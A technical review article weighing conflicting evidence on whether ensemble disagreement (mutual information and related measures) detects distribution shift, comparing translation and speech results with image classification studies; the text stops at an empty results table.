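# Does knowledge uncertainty detect distribution shift? Conflicting findings from sequence tasks and image classification

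## Ensemble disagreement and how it is tested as a shift detector

A neural network returns a prediction for any input of the right format, even one unlike its training data. A classifier trained only on photographs of animals will still label an X-ray as an animal. Distribution shift means that the data a model receives in use comes from a different distribution than its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of flagging individual inputs that come from a different distribution, so that a person or a fallback system can handle them. The usual method computes an uncertainty score for each input and flags those with high scores. Some of these scores measure how much the predictions of several networks trained on the same data differ on a new input. Researchers commonly use this disagreement to estimate knowledge uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that comes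 from what it has not learned.

Studies disagree about whether knowledge uncertainty helps detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023), who studied machine translation in *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, mention the conflict in passing but don't explain it. They write that estimates of knowledge uncertainty are clearly important for OOD detection in autoregressive sequence tasks, where a model produces its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on those before it. They cite earlier support from Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*. They then cite two studies of image classifiers that found the opposite: Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*,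 and Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*. Guoxuan Xia is an author of both the translation paper and one of the image papers, so the conflict is not due to rival research groups.

The studies of sequence tasks and those of image classification both rely mainly on deep ensembles, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) described in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of one network design. Each copy starts from its own random weights and trains on the whole training set in its own random order, and the ensemble averages the probabilities that the copies assign to each answer. The paper recommends five copies by default. It also tests an older method, in which each copy trains on a different random resample of the data, and reports that this hurt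 performance; a network trained that way sees only about 63% of the distinct examples. The members of a deep ensemble therefore share a design, a training objective and a dataset, and differ only because of their random starting weights and data order.

### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Suppose a classifier has $K$ classes and an ensemble has $M$ members. Member $m$ assigns probability $p_m(k)$ to class $k$, and the ensemble's prediction is the average, $\bar p(k) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(k)$. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability:

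$$H[p] = -\sum_{k} p(k)\,\ln p(k)$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. This maximum is 0.693 nats for two classes and 5.30 nats for two hundred.

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, $H[\bar p]$. It can be high because the task itself is ambiguous, as when a smudged digit could be a 1 or a 7, or when a sentence has a dozen good translations. That is data uncertainty, also called aleatoric, and collecting more training data does not remove it. It can also be high because the model has not learned enough, which is knowledge uncertainty, also called epistemic, and here more data does help. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive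 Learning*, separate the two by subtraction. For an ensemble, one averages the entropies of the members' individual predictions, takes this average member entropy as the data uncertainty, and treats what is left as the knowledge uncertainty:

$$\underbrace{H[\bar p]}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m} H[p_m]}_{\text{average member entropy}} + \underbrace{\text{MI}}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

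MI here is the mutual information between the predicted label and the model's parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in label uncertainty that comes from knowing those parameters. In an ensemble, this means learning which of the $M$ networks made the prediction. If all the networks give the same probabilities, learning this doesn't reduce the uncertainty, so MI is zero. MI is large when each network confidently predicts a different class, because the label then depends on which network made the prediction. The split remains standard. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, lists it as the usual choice for OOD detection, for active learning (choosing which examples to label next) and for deciding when a model should withhold its prediction.

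The equation holds for any $M$ sets of probabilities, even random ones, so the algebra cannot establish whether average member entropy follows the ambiguity of the task or whether MI follows missing knowledge. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, report several incoherencies in the two measures and question the idea of an additive split.

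MI has another form that makes the link to disagreement plainer. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$, is a measure of how badly $q$ stands in for $p$. It is zero only when the two are equal, and swapping them changes its value. MI is the average divergence from each member to the ensemble's mean prediction. Malinin and Gales introduced the version with the arguments swapped and named it reverse mutual information (RMI). Averaging the divergence over all pairs of members gives the expected pairwise divergence (EPKL), which turns out to be the sum of the other two:

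$$\text{MI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p), \qquad \text{RMI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_m)$$

$$\text{EPKL} = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_m\sum_n \text{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p_n) = \text{MI} + \text{RMI}$$

MI, RMI and EPKL all measure the members' spread, but only MI is a share of total uncertainty. Subtracting MI from the total leaves the average member entropy. This is not true of RMI or EPKL, and both can exceed the total. Names vary between papers. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define "disagreement" as a sum over members, whereas MI is an average, so their disagreement equals $M$ times MI. Abe and colleagues call MI the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but their main analysis uses the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over classes. Total uncertainty can be split in the same way with this variance in place of MI and $1-\sum_k p(k)^2$ in place of entropy.

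### Three ensembles with the same total uncertainty

Two members and two classes are enough to show what these measures separate. All values are in nats.

| Members' predictions | Total uncertainty | Average member entropy | MI | RMI | EPKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 | 1.61 | 2.25 |
| (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.041 |
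| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every row, so total uncertainty is the same throughout. When the members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to the same class, each prediction has an entropy of $-0.99\ln 0.99 - 0.01\ln 0.01 = 0.056$, so nearly all of the total uncertainty is MI. Both predictions are confident, and at least one must be wrong. When both members assign 0.5 to each class, they agree exactly that the input could be either class, so MI is zero.

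In the middle row, the two members prefer different classes, just as the confident pair do, so a simple vote would split in the same way. But MI is about thirty times smaller, because MI is high only when members disagree confidently. In general, total uncertainty cannot exceed $\ln K$, so MI cannot exceed $\ln K$ minus the average member entropy, and it must be small when the members are individually very unsure. Xia and Bouganis likewise write that high diversity requires the members to disagree confidently.

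RMI rises faster than MI when the members are confident. If their confidence increases from 0.99 to 0.999, MI rises only from 0.637 to 0.685 and cannot exceed 0.693, while RMI rises from 1.61 to 2.76 and has no upper limit. RMI grows whenever a member gives almost no probability to an answer that is likely under the ensemble as a whole.

### Why disagreement should grow away from the training data

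*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) gives the full argument for using disagreement to detect shift. Where training examples are plentiful, they constrain what a network predicts, so members that started from different random weights end up with much the same predictions, including on which inputs are ambiguous. Far from the training examples, the data don't favour one extrapolation over another, so the random differences between members remain. Members should therefore agree confidently on a clear, familiar input. On a familiar but ambiguous input, they should all spread their probability in the same way, like the pair at (0.5, 0.5). On an unfamiliar input, their predictions should differ, ideally by more the further the input lies from the training data.

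Malinin and colleagues use "should" to describe behaviours that a designer wants and would secure by choosing a suitable prior, meaning the assumptions about a network's weights before it sees any data. People who train deep ensembles usually use a standard random initialisation rather than choosing a prior for this purpose. The argument also requires the members to extrapolate differently. A lack of constraint allows this, but networks with the same design and training procedure may still extrapolate alike.

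Early illustrations used data with only one or two input dimensions. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted five networks to 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$ and found that combining them improved the uncertainty estimates, especially further from the observed points. Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks on 3,000 points from three interleaved spirals in a plane. Xia and Bouganis remark that demonstrations of the intuition tend to use such toy, low-dimensional data. On a line or a plane, there are few directions in which to leave the training data, and a plot shows how far away a point is. Even a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, so it can differ from the training images in far more ways, many of which may leave the networks' predictions unchanged.

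Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tested real images. They trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, and trained on dogs and tested on the rest of ImageNet. Uncertainty rose on the unknown classes, and larger ensembles improved the results. But they plotted the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is total uncertainty, so their results are good evidence that ensembles help with unfamiliar inputs and much weaker evidence that disagreement is the reason. They examined disagreement only by eye, in the test with letters. The members agreed most on the letter I, which resembles a 1, and disagreed more on letters that look unlike any digit. A detector based on disagreement would probably miss the I, even though none of the networks had seen that class in training.

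### From labels to sentences

The sums in these formulas run over all possible outputs. That is easy for a classifier with 200 classes and hopeless for a translation model. An autoregressive model builds the probability of an output $y$ from an input $x$ as a product of next-token probabilities,

$$P(y\,|\,x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l\,|\,y_{<l},\,x),$$

where $y_{<l}$ is everything before position $l$. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible outputs of 20 tokens. Nobody can sum over them, and each would need its own pass through the network.

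Malinin and Gales get round this by measuring disagreement along the outputs that the ensemble actually generates. The ensemble first decodes the input with beam search, a procedure that keeps a handful of the most probable partial outputs at every step and returns a few complete ones, the hypotheses. At each position of a hypothesis, every member gives its probabilities for the next token, and all of them see the same preceding tokens. That makes each position an ordinary classification problem with the vocabulary as its classes, so entropy, MI and RMI have their usual definitions there. The score for the whole input is an average over positions and then over hypotheses:

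$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_{b} \pi_b\,\frac{1}{L_b}\sum_{l=1}^{L_b} \text{MI}_l^{(b)}$$

Here $L_b$ is the length of hypothesis $b$. The weights $\pi_b$ sum to one and are larger for hypotheses to which the ensemble assigns higher probability. A temperature setting can make the weights more even. Many experiments use only the best hypothesis, which removes the outer sum.

Dividing by length is necessary because long outputs can have more entropy than short ones, so a score without the division would tend to flag long sentences. But the division also dilutes disagreement that is concentrated in a few tokens. If the members disagree at one token of a 30-token translation as sharply as the confident pair, and agree perfectly everywhere else, the score is $0.637/30 = 0.021$. A translation with the mild disagreement of (0.6, 0.4) against (0.4, 0.6) at every token gets almost the same score.

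There is a subtler cost, and it is why RMI exists. The exact sequence-level MI calls for outputs drawn from each member separately, whereas ordinary decoding draws from the ensemble as a whole. The token-by-token average of MI is therefore an approximation that stays inexact however many outputs one samples. RMI takes its average over the ensemble's own outputs, so sampling from the ensemble estimates it correctly in the limit, at no extra cost. RMI also comes in a version that ignores the tokens the ensemble did not choose. For a hypothesis $y$ it is

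$$\text{RMI}(x) \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{1}{L}\ln\frac{P_{\text{ens}}(y\,|\,x)}{P_m(y\,|\,x)},$$

where $P_{\text{ens}}$ is the ensemble's probability and $P_m$ is member $m$'s. The score rises when members find the ensemble's own translation improbable. Malinin and Gales describe this version as noisier than the token average but more sensitive to the particular hypotheses.

An ensemble of sequence models must also average its members' predictions, either at each token or over the probabilities of whole sentences. Malinin and Gales decode with the token-level average, which gave slightly better translations and transcriptions. Classifiers don't require this choice. The measure is therefore defined the same way for a single prediction on images and on text, but in translation it takes several more steps to get from that measure to the reported number.

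### How researchers score a detector

A detector computes a score $U(x)$ for each input and rejects the input as out-of-distribution (OOD) if the score is at or above a threshold. To evaluate the detector, researchers mix inputs from the training distribution (in-distribution inputs) with inputs from other distributions and check how well the score separates them.

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Perfect separation gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. A value below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to get lower uncertainty scores than in-distribution ones, which happens with total uncertainty in some of the translation experiments.

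The image literature often also reports FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The threshold is set so that the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. If it accepts 950 of 1,000 in-distribution images and 600 of 1,000 OOD images, FPR@95 is 60%. Lower is better, and random guessing gives 95%. AUROC covers every possible threshold, while FPR@95 depends on a single one, set by the most uncertain 5% of in-distribution inputs. A score with a respectable AUROC can therefore do badly on FPR@95 if slightly more than 5% of in-distribution inputs score very high.

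Both metrics use only the order of the scores, so the result is the same whether the scores are in nats or bits, and whether they are summed or averaged over ensemble members. Dividing by sentence length does change the result, because it changes the order.

The choice of OOD data matters at least as much as the metric. Xia and Bouganis study new-class shift. Their networks are trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and the OOD images show things outside those classes, from other everyday objects to tissue samples and frames from colonoscopy videos. Any label the network gives such an image is wrong, so rejecting the image is always right. Abe and colleagues study same-class shift, where the correct answer is still among the trained classes. Some of their test sets are fresh collections that follow the original procedure, one draws the same ten classes from a different source of images, and others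 add blur, fog or similar corruptions. A network may classify a slightly blurred cat correctly and with good reason. Low disagreement on that image could therefore be interpreted either as a missed shift or as a sign that the ensemble has learned enough to classify it.

Translation has no fixed list of classes, so the distinction between same-class shift and new classes applies only loosely. An English medical article given to an English–German system trained on news resembles same-class shift, because it still has a correct German translation. A French sentence given to the same system is closer to a new class.

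### Three claims about disagreement

"Disagreement detects shift" can mean three things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

The weakest claim is that disagreement detects shift better than chance, with an AUROC above 50%. Disagreement can do this without providing any information beyond average member entropy. In a hypothetical example, half of the familiar inputs are easy, with an average member entropy of 0.1 and a disagreement (MI) of 0.02, and half are hard, with values of 1.0 and 0.10. The shifted data have the same values for each kind of input, but 90% of the inputs are hard and 10% are easy. Because there are more hard inputs, the mean MI rises from 0.06 to 0.092, and MI detects the shift with an AUROC of 70%. Average member entropy has the same AUROC, and using both measures is no better than using either alone.

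Practitioners are more likely to care whether disagreement detects shift better than total uncertainty does. Anyone with an ensemble can compute both scores from the same predictions, so the comparison is fair and they can use whichever works better. Some studies also compare disagreement with the entropy of a single network. If disagreement does worse, an ensemble used only for its disagreement score is a worse detector than one network.

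The remaining claim is that disagreement improves shift detection beyond what average member entropy achieves alone. This may hold even where disagreement alone performs worse than total uncertainty, since a weak signal can still improve a strong one. Total uncertainty is the sum of average member entropy and MI, so one test is to compare it with average member entropy alone. This test can understate the value of MI because the sum weights both parts equally. If MI varies much less than average member entropy, it will hardly change the ranking of inputs, however informative it is. Abe and colleagues test the claim more directly by checking whether members' predictions vary more on shifted inputs than on familiar ones with the same average uncertainty. If disagreement is a separate signal of shift, the predictions on shifted inputs should vary more at every level of average uncertainty.

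An aside in Fathullah and colleagues treats these claims as one. It reports that the image studies found knowledge uncertainty "not useful for indicating distributional shifts". Abe and colleagues found that ensemble members' predictions vary more on shifted images, but that the difference nearly disappears once average uncertainty is held fixed. This is evidence against the claim that disagreement adds information beyond average uncertainty, but not against the claim that it detects shift better than chance. The translation result that Fathullah and colleagues contrast with the image studies is mostly a comparison with total uncertainty, so the contrast is partly between answers to different questions. Xia and Bouganis come closest to contradicting the translation result directly, because they compare disagreement with total uncertainty on the same detection task and find that disagreement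 usually does worse.

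## The case that disagreement detects shift: translation and speech

Most sentences have several good translations, so even a well-trained model spreads probability over the alternatives, and its total uncertainty is high on many familiar sentences. For translation, Malinin and Gales value disagreement between ensemble members because it excludes this ambiguity, which well-trained members should agree on.

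Suppose five next words are equally good at some point in a familiar sentence, and every member gives each of them a probability of 0.2. Total uncertainty is $\ln 5 = 1.61$ nats and MI is zero. On an unfamiliar sentence, two members confidently pick different words, as in the earlier example, so MI is 0.637 nats and total uncertainty is 0.693 nats. Ranking the sentences by MI correctly identifies the unfamiliar one, but ranking them by total uncertainty reverses the order.

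Total uncertainty can also fail by being too low on unusual input. A translation model that receives text in the wrong language often copies it into the output with high confidence, so its entropy falls below the level for ordinary English. Disagreement can still detect the shift if the ensemble members copy with different degrees of confidence. If this argument is right, disagreement should help most where the task is ambiguous or where unusual inputs make the models overconfident. It should help much less in speech recognition, which usually has one correct answer.

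### Ten translation models and six speech recognisers

Malinin and Gales trained ten large transformers, the standard network design for translation, to turn English into German. They used 4.5 million sentence pairs from policy documents, news and the web. The in-distribution test set is 3,003 English sentences from news articles. One OOD set contains the same sentences with their tokens shuffled, and two others contain French and German sentences from the same news collection. These three sets have the same subject matter as the in-distribution set, so a change of topic cannot explain successful detection. The fourth OOD set contains transcripts of English audiobooks, which Malinin and Gales treat as spoken English.

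For speech, they trained six recognisers on LibriSpeech, a corpus with 960 hours of training recordings of people reading books aloud. The OOD recordings are noisier and harder readings from the same corpus, business meetings in English, and French speech.

The table gives AUROC (%) for the English–German models when each score uses only the ensemble's best translation. Unlike the token-averaged version, the whole-sequence version of total uncertainty, $-\frac{1}{L}\ln P_{\text{ens}}(y\,|\,x)$, uses only the probability of the translation that the ensemble produced.

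| OOD input | Total uncertainty, token-averaged | Total uncertainty, whole-sequence | MI | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 26.4 | 18.5 | 63.0 | 72.1 |
| German text | 39.8 | 28.7 | 74.4 | 80.1 |
| Shuffled English | 82.2 | 82.7 | 96.4 | 96.7 |
| Spoken English | 65.7 | 71.8 | 72.8 | 72.2 |

On French and German text, both versions of total uncertainty perform worse than chance, while both measures of disagreement perform well above it. On shuffled English, total uncertainty already works, but RMI still scores more than 14 points higher.

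The advantage on spoken English is much less secure. Most of it disappears if the whole-sequence estimate replaces the token-averaged entropy. With five hypotheses instead of one, the best scores are 74.1% for total uncertainty and 75.0% for RMI. Malinin and Gales weighted the five hypotheses more evenly for translation than for speech, because even weights improved detection in translation and worsened it in speech. They seem to have chosen the weights using the detection tasks themselves, so the five-hypothesis results may be slightly inflated. The single-hypothesis results in the table don't depend on the weights.

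An AUROC of 26.4% is still informative, because a detector that flagged the most confident translations instead of the least confident would score 73.6% on French text, slightly above RMI. But the same reversal would lower the score on shuffled English to 17.8%. People who deploy a detector rarely know in advance what kind of unusual input will arrive, so it matters that disagreement tends to be higher on the shifted inputs in all four sets.

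The foreign-language results also suggest that disagreement adds information beyond average member entropy. On French text, total uncertainty ranks inputs the wrong way round, while MI, one of its two parts, ranks them correctly, so the other part, average member entropy, must be pulling the total down. That is hard to explain if MI merely rises and falls with average member entropy. The evidence is indirect, though, because Malinin and Gales did not compare foreign and familiar sentences with the same average member entropy.

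Total uncertainty fails on French partly because it is divided by length. With five hypotheses, removing the division raises its AUROC from 27.1% to 63.7%, and that of token-averaged RMI from 74.8% to 83.0%. Malinin and Gales suggest that a longer sentence is more likely to contain a token that the models fail to copy, and that dividing by length masks their sharp disagreement on that token. But removing the division lowers total uncertainty's AUROC by about 14 points on spoken English and 17 on shuffled English.

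### A language the models had never seen

Malinin and Gales repeated the experiment with ten English–French models and about nine times as much training text. RMI, again computed from the best translation alone, improved on three of the four sets. It reached 78.3% on spoken English (against 64.1% for token-averaged total uncertainty), 98.6% on shuffled English (against 92.7%) and 88.9% on French text (against 55.2%).

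On German text, however, RMI scored 40.4%, well above total uncertainty's 12.4% but still worse than chance. MI scored 35.1%. Only whole-sequence RMI over five hypotheses did better than chance, at about 68%.

This failure is a problem for the theory, which predicts that members should disagree more on the less familiar language. These models write French, and their training pairs contain no German. The English–German models also score higher on the language they write, though the gap is smaller, with an RMI of 80.1% on German and 72.1% on French. Malinin and Gales explain that copying is so strong on an unfamiliar language that it reduces disagreement as well. They conclude that designers need to eliminate the copying, which implies that disagreement is not a reliable signal when models copy.

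### How the result depends on the measure of disagreement

Earlier work on translation had measured disagreement more simply, by comparing the wording of each member's translation. Malinin and Gales tested a version of this based on BLEU, the usual measure of how many short word sequences two translations share. It takes the difference between a perfect BLEU score and the score for each pair of translations, squares it, and averages the results. This detector scored 80.8% on shuffled English and 65.1% on spoken English, but only 46.8% on French text and 36.1% on German. When members copy a foreign sentence, they produce the same words, so comparing their wording shows no disagreement. The disagreement that detects foreign text is in the probabilities the members assign to largely the same output.

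For MI, it matters a great deal whether the ensemble averages those probabilities at each token or over whole sentences. Token-level combination gives every member the same weight at each position. Under whole-sequence combination, the predicted probability for token $k$ becomes a weighted average,

$$\bar p_l(k) = \sum_m w_m\,p_m(k), \qquad w_m \propto P_m(y_{<l}\,|\,x),$$

where the weight $w_m$ grows with the probability that member $m$ gave to the preceding tokens. If one member of a pair gives each of the first ten tokens twice the probability that the other does, its weight is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times larger, and the ensemble's prediction for the eleventh token is practically that member's own.

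Whole-sequence combination lowers the AUROC of MI for the English–German models from 63.0% to 22.7% on French text, from 74.4% to 41.1% on German, from 96.4% to 69.3% on shuffled English and from 72.8% to 57.1% on spoken English. The networks and their translations are the same in both cases, and only the method of combination differs. The AUROC of RMI never falls by more than about two points.

Malinin and Gales do not determine the reason, but the weights are a plausible cause. MI equals the total entropy minus the average member entropy only if the ensemble's prediction is the equal-weight average of its members. If a single confident member dominates the prediction, the subtraction can give a negative number, because members with little weight in the prediction still count equally in the average entropy. A reader who sees that "MI" failed on a sequence task therefore needs to know how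 the researchers combined the members before drawing any conclusion about knowledge uncertainty.

Disagreement can still detect shift when all the ensemble members come from one training run. Malinin and Gales also built an ensemble from ten successive saved states of a single run, which takes less compute than training each member separately. Using whole-sequence RMI over five hypotheses, it matched the full ensemble's 75.0% on spoken English and came close on shuffled English, with 94.7% against 96.5%. It fell further behind on foreign text, with 73.2% against 79.6% for French and 82.3% against 89.2% for German.

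### Speech recognition and the detection of errors

In speech recognition, disagreement has almost no advantage over total uncertainty. On the noisier readings, token-averaged total uncertainty scores 76.7% and RMI scores 76.6%. On the meetings they score 97.5% and 96.2%, and on French speech both score 99.9%. Malinin and Gales attribute this partly to the low ambiguity of speech, and the argument for disagreement does predict little advantage when ambiguity is low. The results fit that prediction but test it only weakly, because two of the three sets leave hardly any room for improvement.

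Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from detecting bad outputs, and total uncertainty is better than disagreement at detecting bad outputs. Malinin and Gales tested this by sorting outputs from most to least uncertain and replacing them with correct references in that order. A useful score puts the bad outputs first, so average quality rises quickly. They summarise how quickly quality rises as a prediction rejection ratio, which is 100% for a perfect ordering and 0% for a random one.

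For English–German translation, total uncertainty over the whole sequence reaches 45.8%, and the best measure of disagreement reaches 28.9%. For English–French, the values are 39.0% and 32.4%. The gap is smaller on clean speech, where the values are 65.9% and 61.0%. Total uncertainty is also better at finding individual wrong words in transcripts. Malinin and Gales tested this only for speech because a translation can differ from its reference at many words and still be correct.

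The whole-sequence form accounts for some of the performance in translation. Token-averaged entropy scores only 28.1% for English–German, about the same as MI's 27.3%, and 25.9% for English–French, below MI's 29.8%. Entropy depends on the probability of every word the ensemble might have written, including good alternatives, and is a weak measure of the quality of the words it did write. The translation figures also warrant some caution, because Malinin and Gales judge quality by overlap with one reference translation, so a good translation in different words scores badly.

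The difference between the two kinds of uncertainty helps explain the result. A model can make a mistake because the input is ambiguous, even when it has seen thousands of similar inputs, and a score that disregards ambiguity will miss such mistakes. Disagreement can therefore detect French input without being a good way to choose which translations to check by hand.

### Shifts between kinds of English

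Foreign and shuffled text are extreme inputs, and a simple language identifier would catch many of the foreign sentences. Fathullah and colleagues tested shifts that a translation service is more likely to miss. Their OOD texts are medical articles, informal Reddit comments and Wikipedia articles about Kyoto, all in English. Their smaller ensemble has five English–German transformers, and its in-distribution test set is the news collection that Malinin and Gales used. Their larger one has five English–Russian transformers, which they trained on 58 million sentence pairs and tested against more recent news. The knowledge-uncertainty score is MI throughout, and the table gives AUROC in per cent.

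| OOD text | English–German, total | English–German, MI | English–Russian, total | English–Russian, MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 48.0 | 61.9 | 39.3 | 53.2 |
| Reddit | 64.5 | 63.7 | 70.8 | 69.0 |
| Kyoto | 30.1 | 44.0 | 51.0 | 60.3 |

MI scores 9 to 14 points higher than total uncertainty on the medical and Kyoto texts and slightly lower on Reddit. A single English–German model scores 47.5%, 63.5% and 30.6% using its own entropy, so averaging five models hardly changes how well total uncertainty detects shift. Nearly all of the ensemble's benefit on the medical and Kyoto texts comes from measuring how much its members disagree.

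In the English–German case, the Reddit deficit is small enough to be noise. Fathullah and colleagues repeated that experiment with five ensembles that took less compute to train, each consisting of networks saved at intervals during one training run. Total uncertainty averaged 63.8% and MI averaged 63.1%, with a variation of about one point either way. On informal text, disagreement seems neither to help nor to do much harm.

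Disagreement is a weak detector even where it beats total uncertainty. The smaller ensemble's score on the Kyoto articles is still below chance, and the larger one's score on medical text is barely above it. Total uncertainty does so badly in part because the models grow more confident towards the end of long outputs, and some of these texts are long. MI improves on this poor baseline, but not enough for a translation service to rely on it. A single network trained to imitate the ensemble detects all three shifts better than the ensemble's disagreement does.

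It is also unclear whether a detector should flag the medical text at all. Malinin and Gales's English–German ensemble scored 32.1 BLEU on the same medical collection, against 30.1 on news, and gave the correct medical translations a higher probability per token. BLEU scores from different test sets aren't strictly comparable, but these results don't suggest that the models translated medical English poorly. Low disagreement on this text may therefore mean that the ensemble has learned enough to translate it, as with the slightly blurred cat.

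### Does disagreement still win against stronger baselines?

Total uncertainty is an easy opponent when it falls below chance. Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, set ensembles against a method that ignores the output altogether. It takes the vector $h(x)$ that the model's encoder, the part that reads the input, computes for a sentence, and measures how far this vector lies from those of the training sentences:

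$$U(x) = (h(x)-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h(x)-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the training vectors and $\Sigma$ is their covariance, so a difference from the mean counts for more in directions where the training vectors vary little. The result is the squared Mahalanobis distance. Computing it requires only one network, and the distance can be large even for a sentence the model copies confidently, if the sentence's encoding is unusual.

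Vazhentsev and colleagues built their ensembles from five copies of mBART, a multilingual model with 611 million parameters, fine-tuned on translation with different random seeds. The table gives the AUROC values they reported, in per cent, using token-level combination for the ensembles.

| Trained task and OOD input | Total, token-averaged | Total, whole-sequence | MI | Encoder distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
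| English–German, shuffled | 58 | 58 | 77 | 100 |
| English–German, French text | 30 | 36 | 58 | 92 |
| English–German, spoken English | 73 | 80 | 97 | 100 |
| English–German, Reddit | 64 | 65 | 66 | 75 |
| English–Russian, shuffled | 88 | 88 | 82 | 95 |
| English–Russian, French text | 83 | 88 | 65 | 74 |
| English–Russian, spoken English | 89 | 97 | 95 | 86 |
| English–Russian, Reddit | 81 | 78 | 70 | 72 |

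The older finding holds for English–German, where MI beats both forms of total uncertainty on all four sets, by as much as 28 points on French text and by a point or two on Reddit. It mostly reverses for English–Russian, where MI beats token-averaged total uncertainty only on spoken English and never beats the whole-sequence version. So disagreement does not always have an advantage in translation, even with the same base model and the same kinds of shift. According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, the English–German model copies French and shuffled text into its output, while the scores for total uncertainty do not collapse in a comparable way for English–Russian.

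The encoder distance beats MI on seven of the eight sets, but whole-sequence total uncertainty beats the distance on three of the four English–Russian sets. A single network's average token probability does about as well there as the five-member ensemble, which leaves little reason to use an ensemble. The distance is also faster to compute. In a timing test on shuffled English, the ensemble scores took 9,533 seconds, while ordinary translation with one model took 834 and the encoder distance added another 152. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* also reports high accuracy from a lightweight detector on summarisation and translation.

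The spoken-English rows probably make detection look easier than it is. The examples Vazhentsev and colleagues print from this set are entirely in capital letters, so a high score may reflect capitalization more than any difference between speech and writing.

A more basic reservation is that the ensemble's members, which are fine-tuned copies of one pre-trained model, seem to disagree very little. Total uncertainty and average member entropy have the same reported AUROC on all eight sets, as expected if MI is too small to affect the sum. MI, RMI and EPKL also have identical values on every set. This happens when predictions are close together, as with the earlier pair at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), because all three measures then rank inputs in the same order. Malinin and Gales's independently trained networks gave clearly different results on French text, 63.0% for MI and 72.1% for RMI.

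The comparison is therefore weaker evidence against ensembles trained from scratch than against ensembles of fine-tuned copies. For large language models, most people could afford only the fine-tuned copies. But mBART is small by current standards, and its behaviour on translation may not carry over to a modern model that answers open-ended prompts.

How the members are combined matters in these experiments too. When Vazhentsev and colleagues combined them over whole sequences, MI got worse on seven of the eight sets and fell below chance on five. RMI was less reliable here than it had been for Malinin and Gales. It rose from 58% to 86% on French text for the English–German models but fell below chance on three of the English–Russian sets.

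Disagreement did worse at detecting shift in summarisation than in translation. Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned ensembles of five BART models (a smaller English-language relative of mBART) on news, emails, film reviews and debates. They tested each ensemble on the other three kinds of text and on shuffled versions of its own. MI beat token-averaged total uncertainty in only 5 of the 16 pairings, once by a single point. The encoder distance beat MI in 15 of the 16. On shuffled text, which had been one of disagreement's best cases in translation, total uncertainty beat MI in all four tests.

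A detector that combined disagreement with the encoder distance might still do better than either alone, but Vazhentsev and colleagues report no such combination. Their question-answering experiment shows how badly disagreement can fail on its own. They used a pre-trained T5 model without further training, and they appear to have built the ensemble with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network on each run, rather than using a deep ensemble. When English questions were the familiar input and Russian questions the OOD input, MI scored 7% and the encoder distance scored 100%. The model answered the Russian questions with meaningless fragments, and its variants agreed more on those than on the answers to ordinary English questions.

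## The case that it does not: image classification

Most photographs in a classification dataset have one correct label, so a trained network is confident about most familiar images. Total uncertainty should therefore detect shift better on photographs than in translation, where it is high even on ordinary inputs because a sentence can be translated well in many ways. If the argument from translation is right, disagreement should have a smaller advantage over total uncertainty on images, as it does in speech recognition. But in one large test, disagreement among five networks detected unfamiliar images less well than the entropy of a single network.

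### Photographs of things the networks had not learned

For that test, Xia and Bouganis trained five copies of ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their nine OOD sets vary widely in difficulty. One contains other ImageNet classes that resemble the 200, and two contain everyday objects from other photo collections. The other six are species photographs from iNaturalist, textures, tissue samples, colonoscopy frames, random noise, and ImageNet-O, a set of images chosen because a trained network classifies them with high confidence.

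The table gives the mean over all nine sets and the results on iNaturalist, both in per cent. The energy score in the last two rows is a different kind of detector, defined in the next subsection.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR@95 | iNaturalist AUROC | iNaturalist FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
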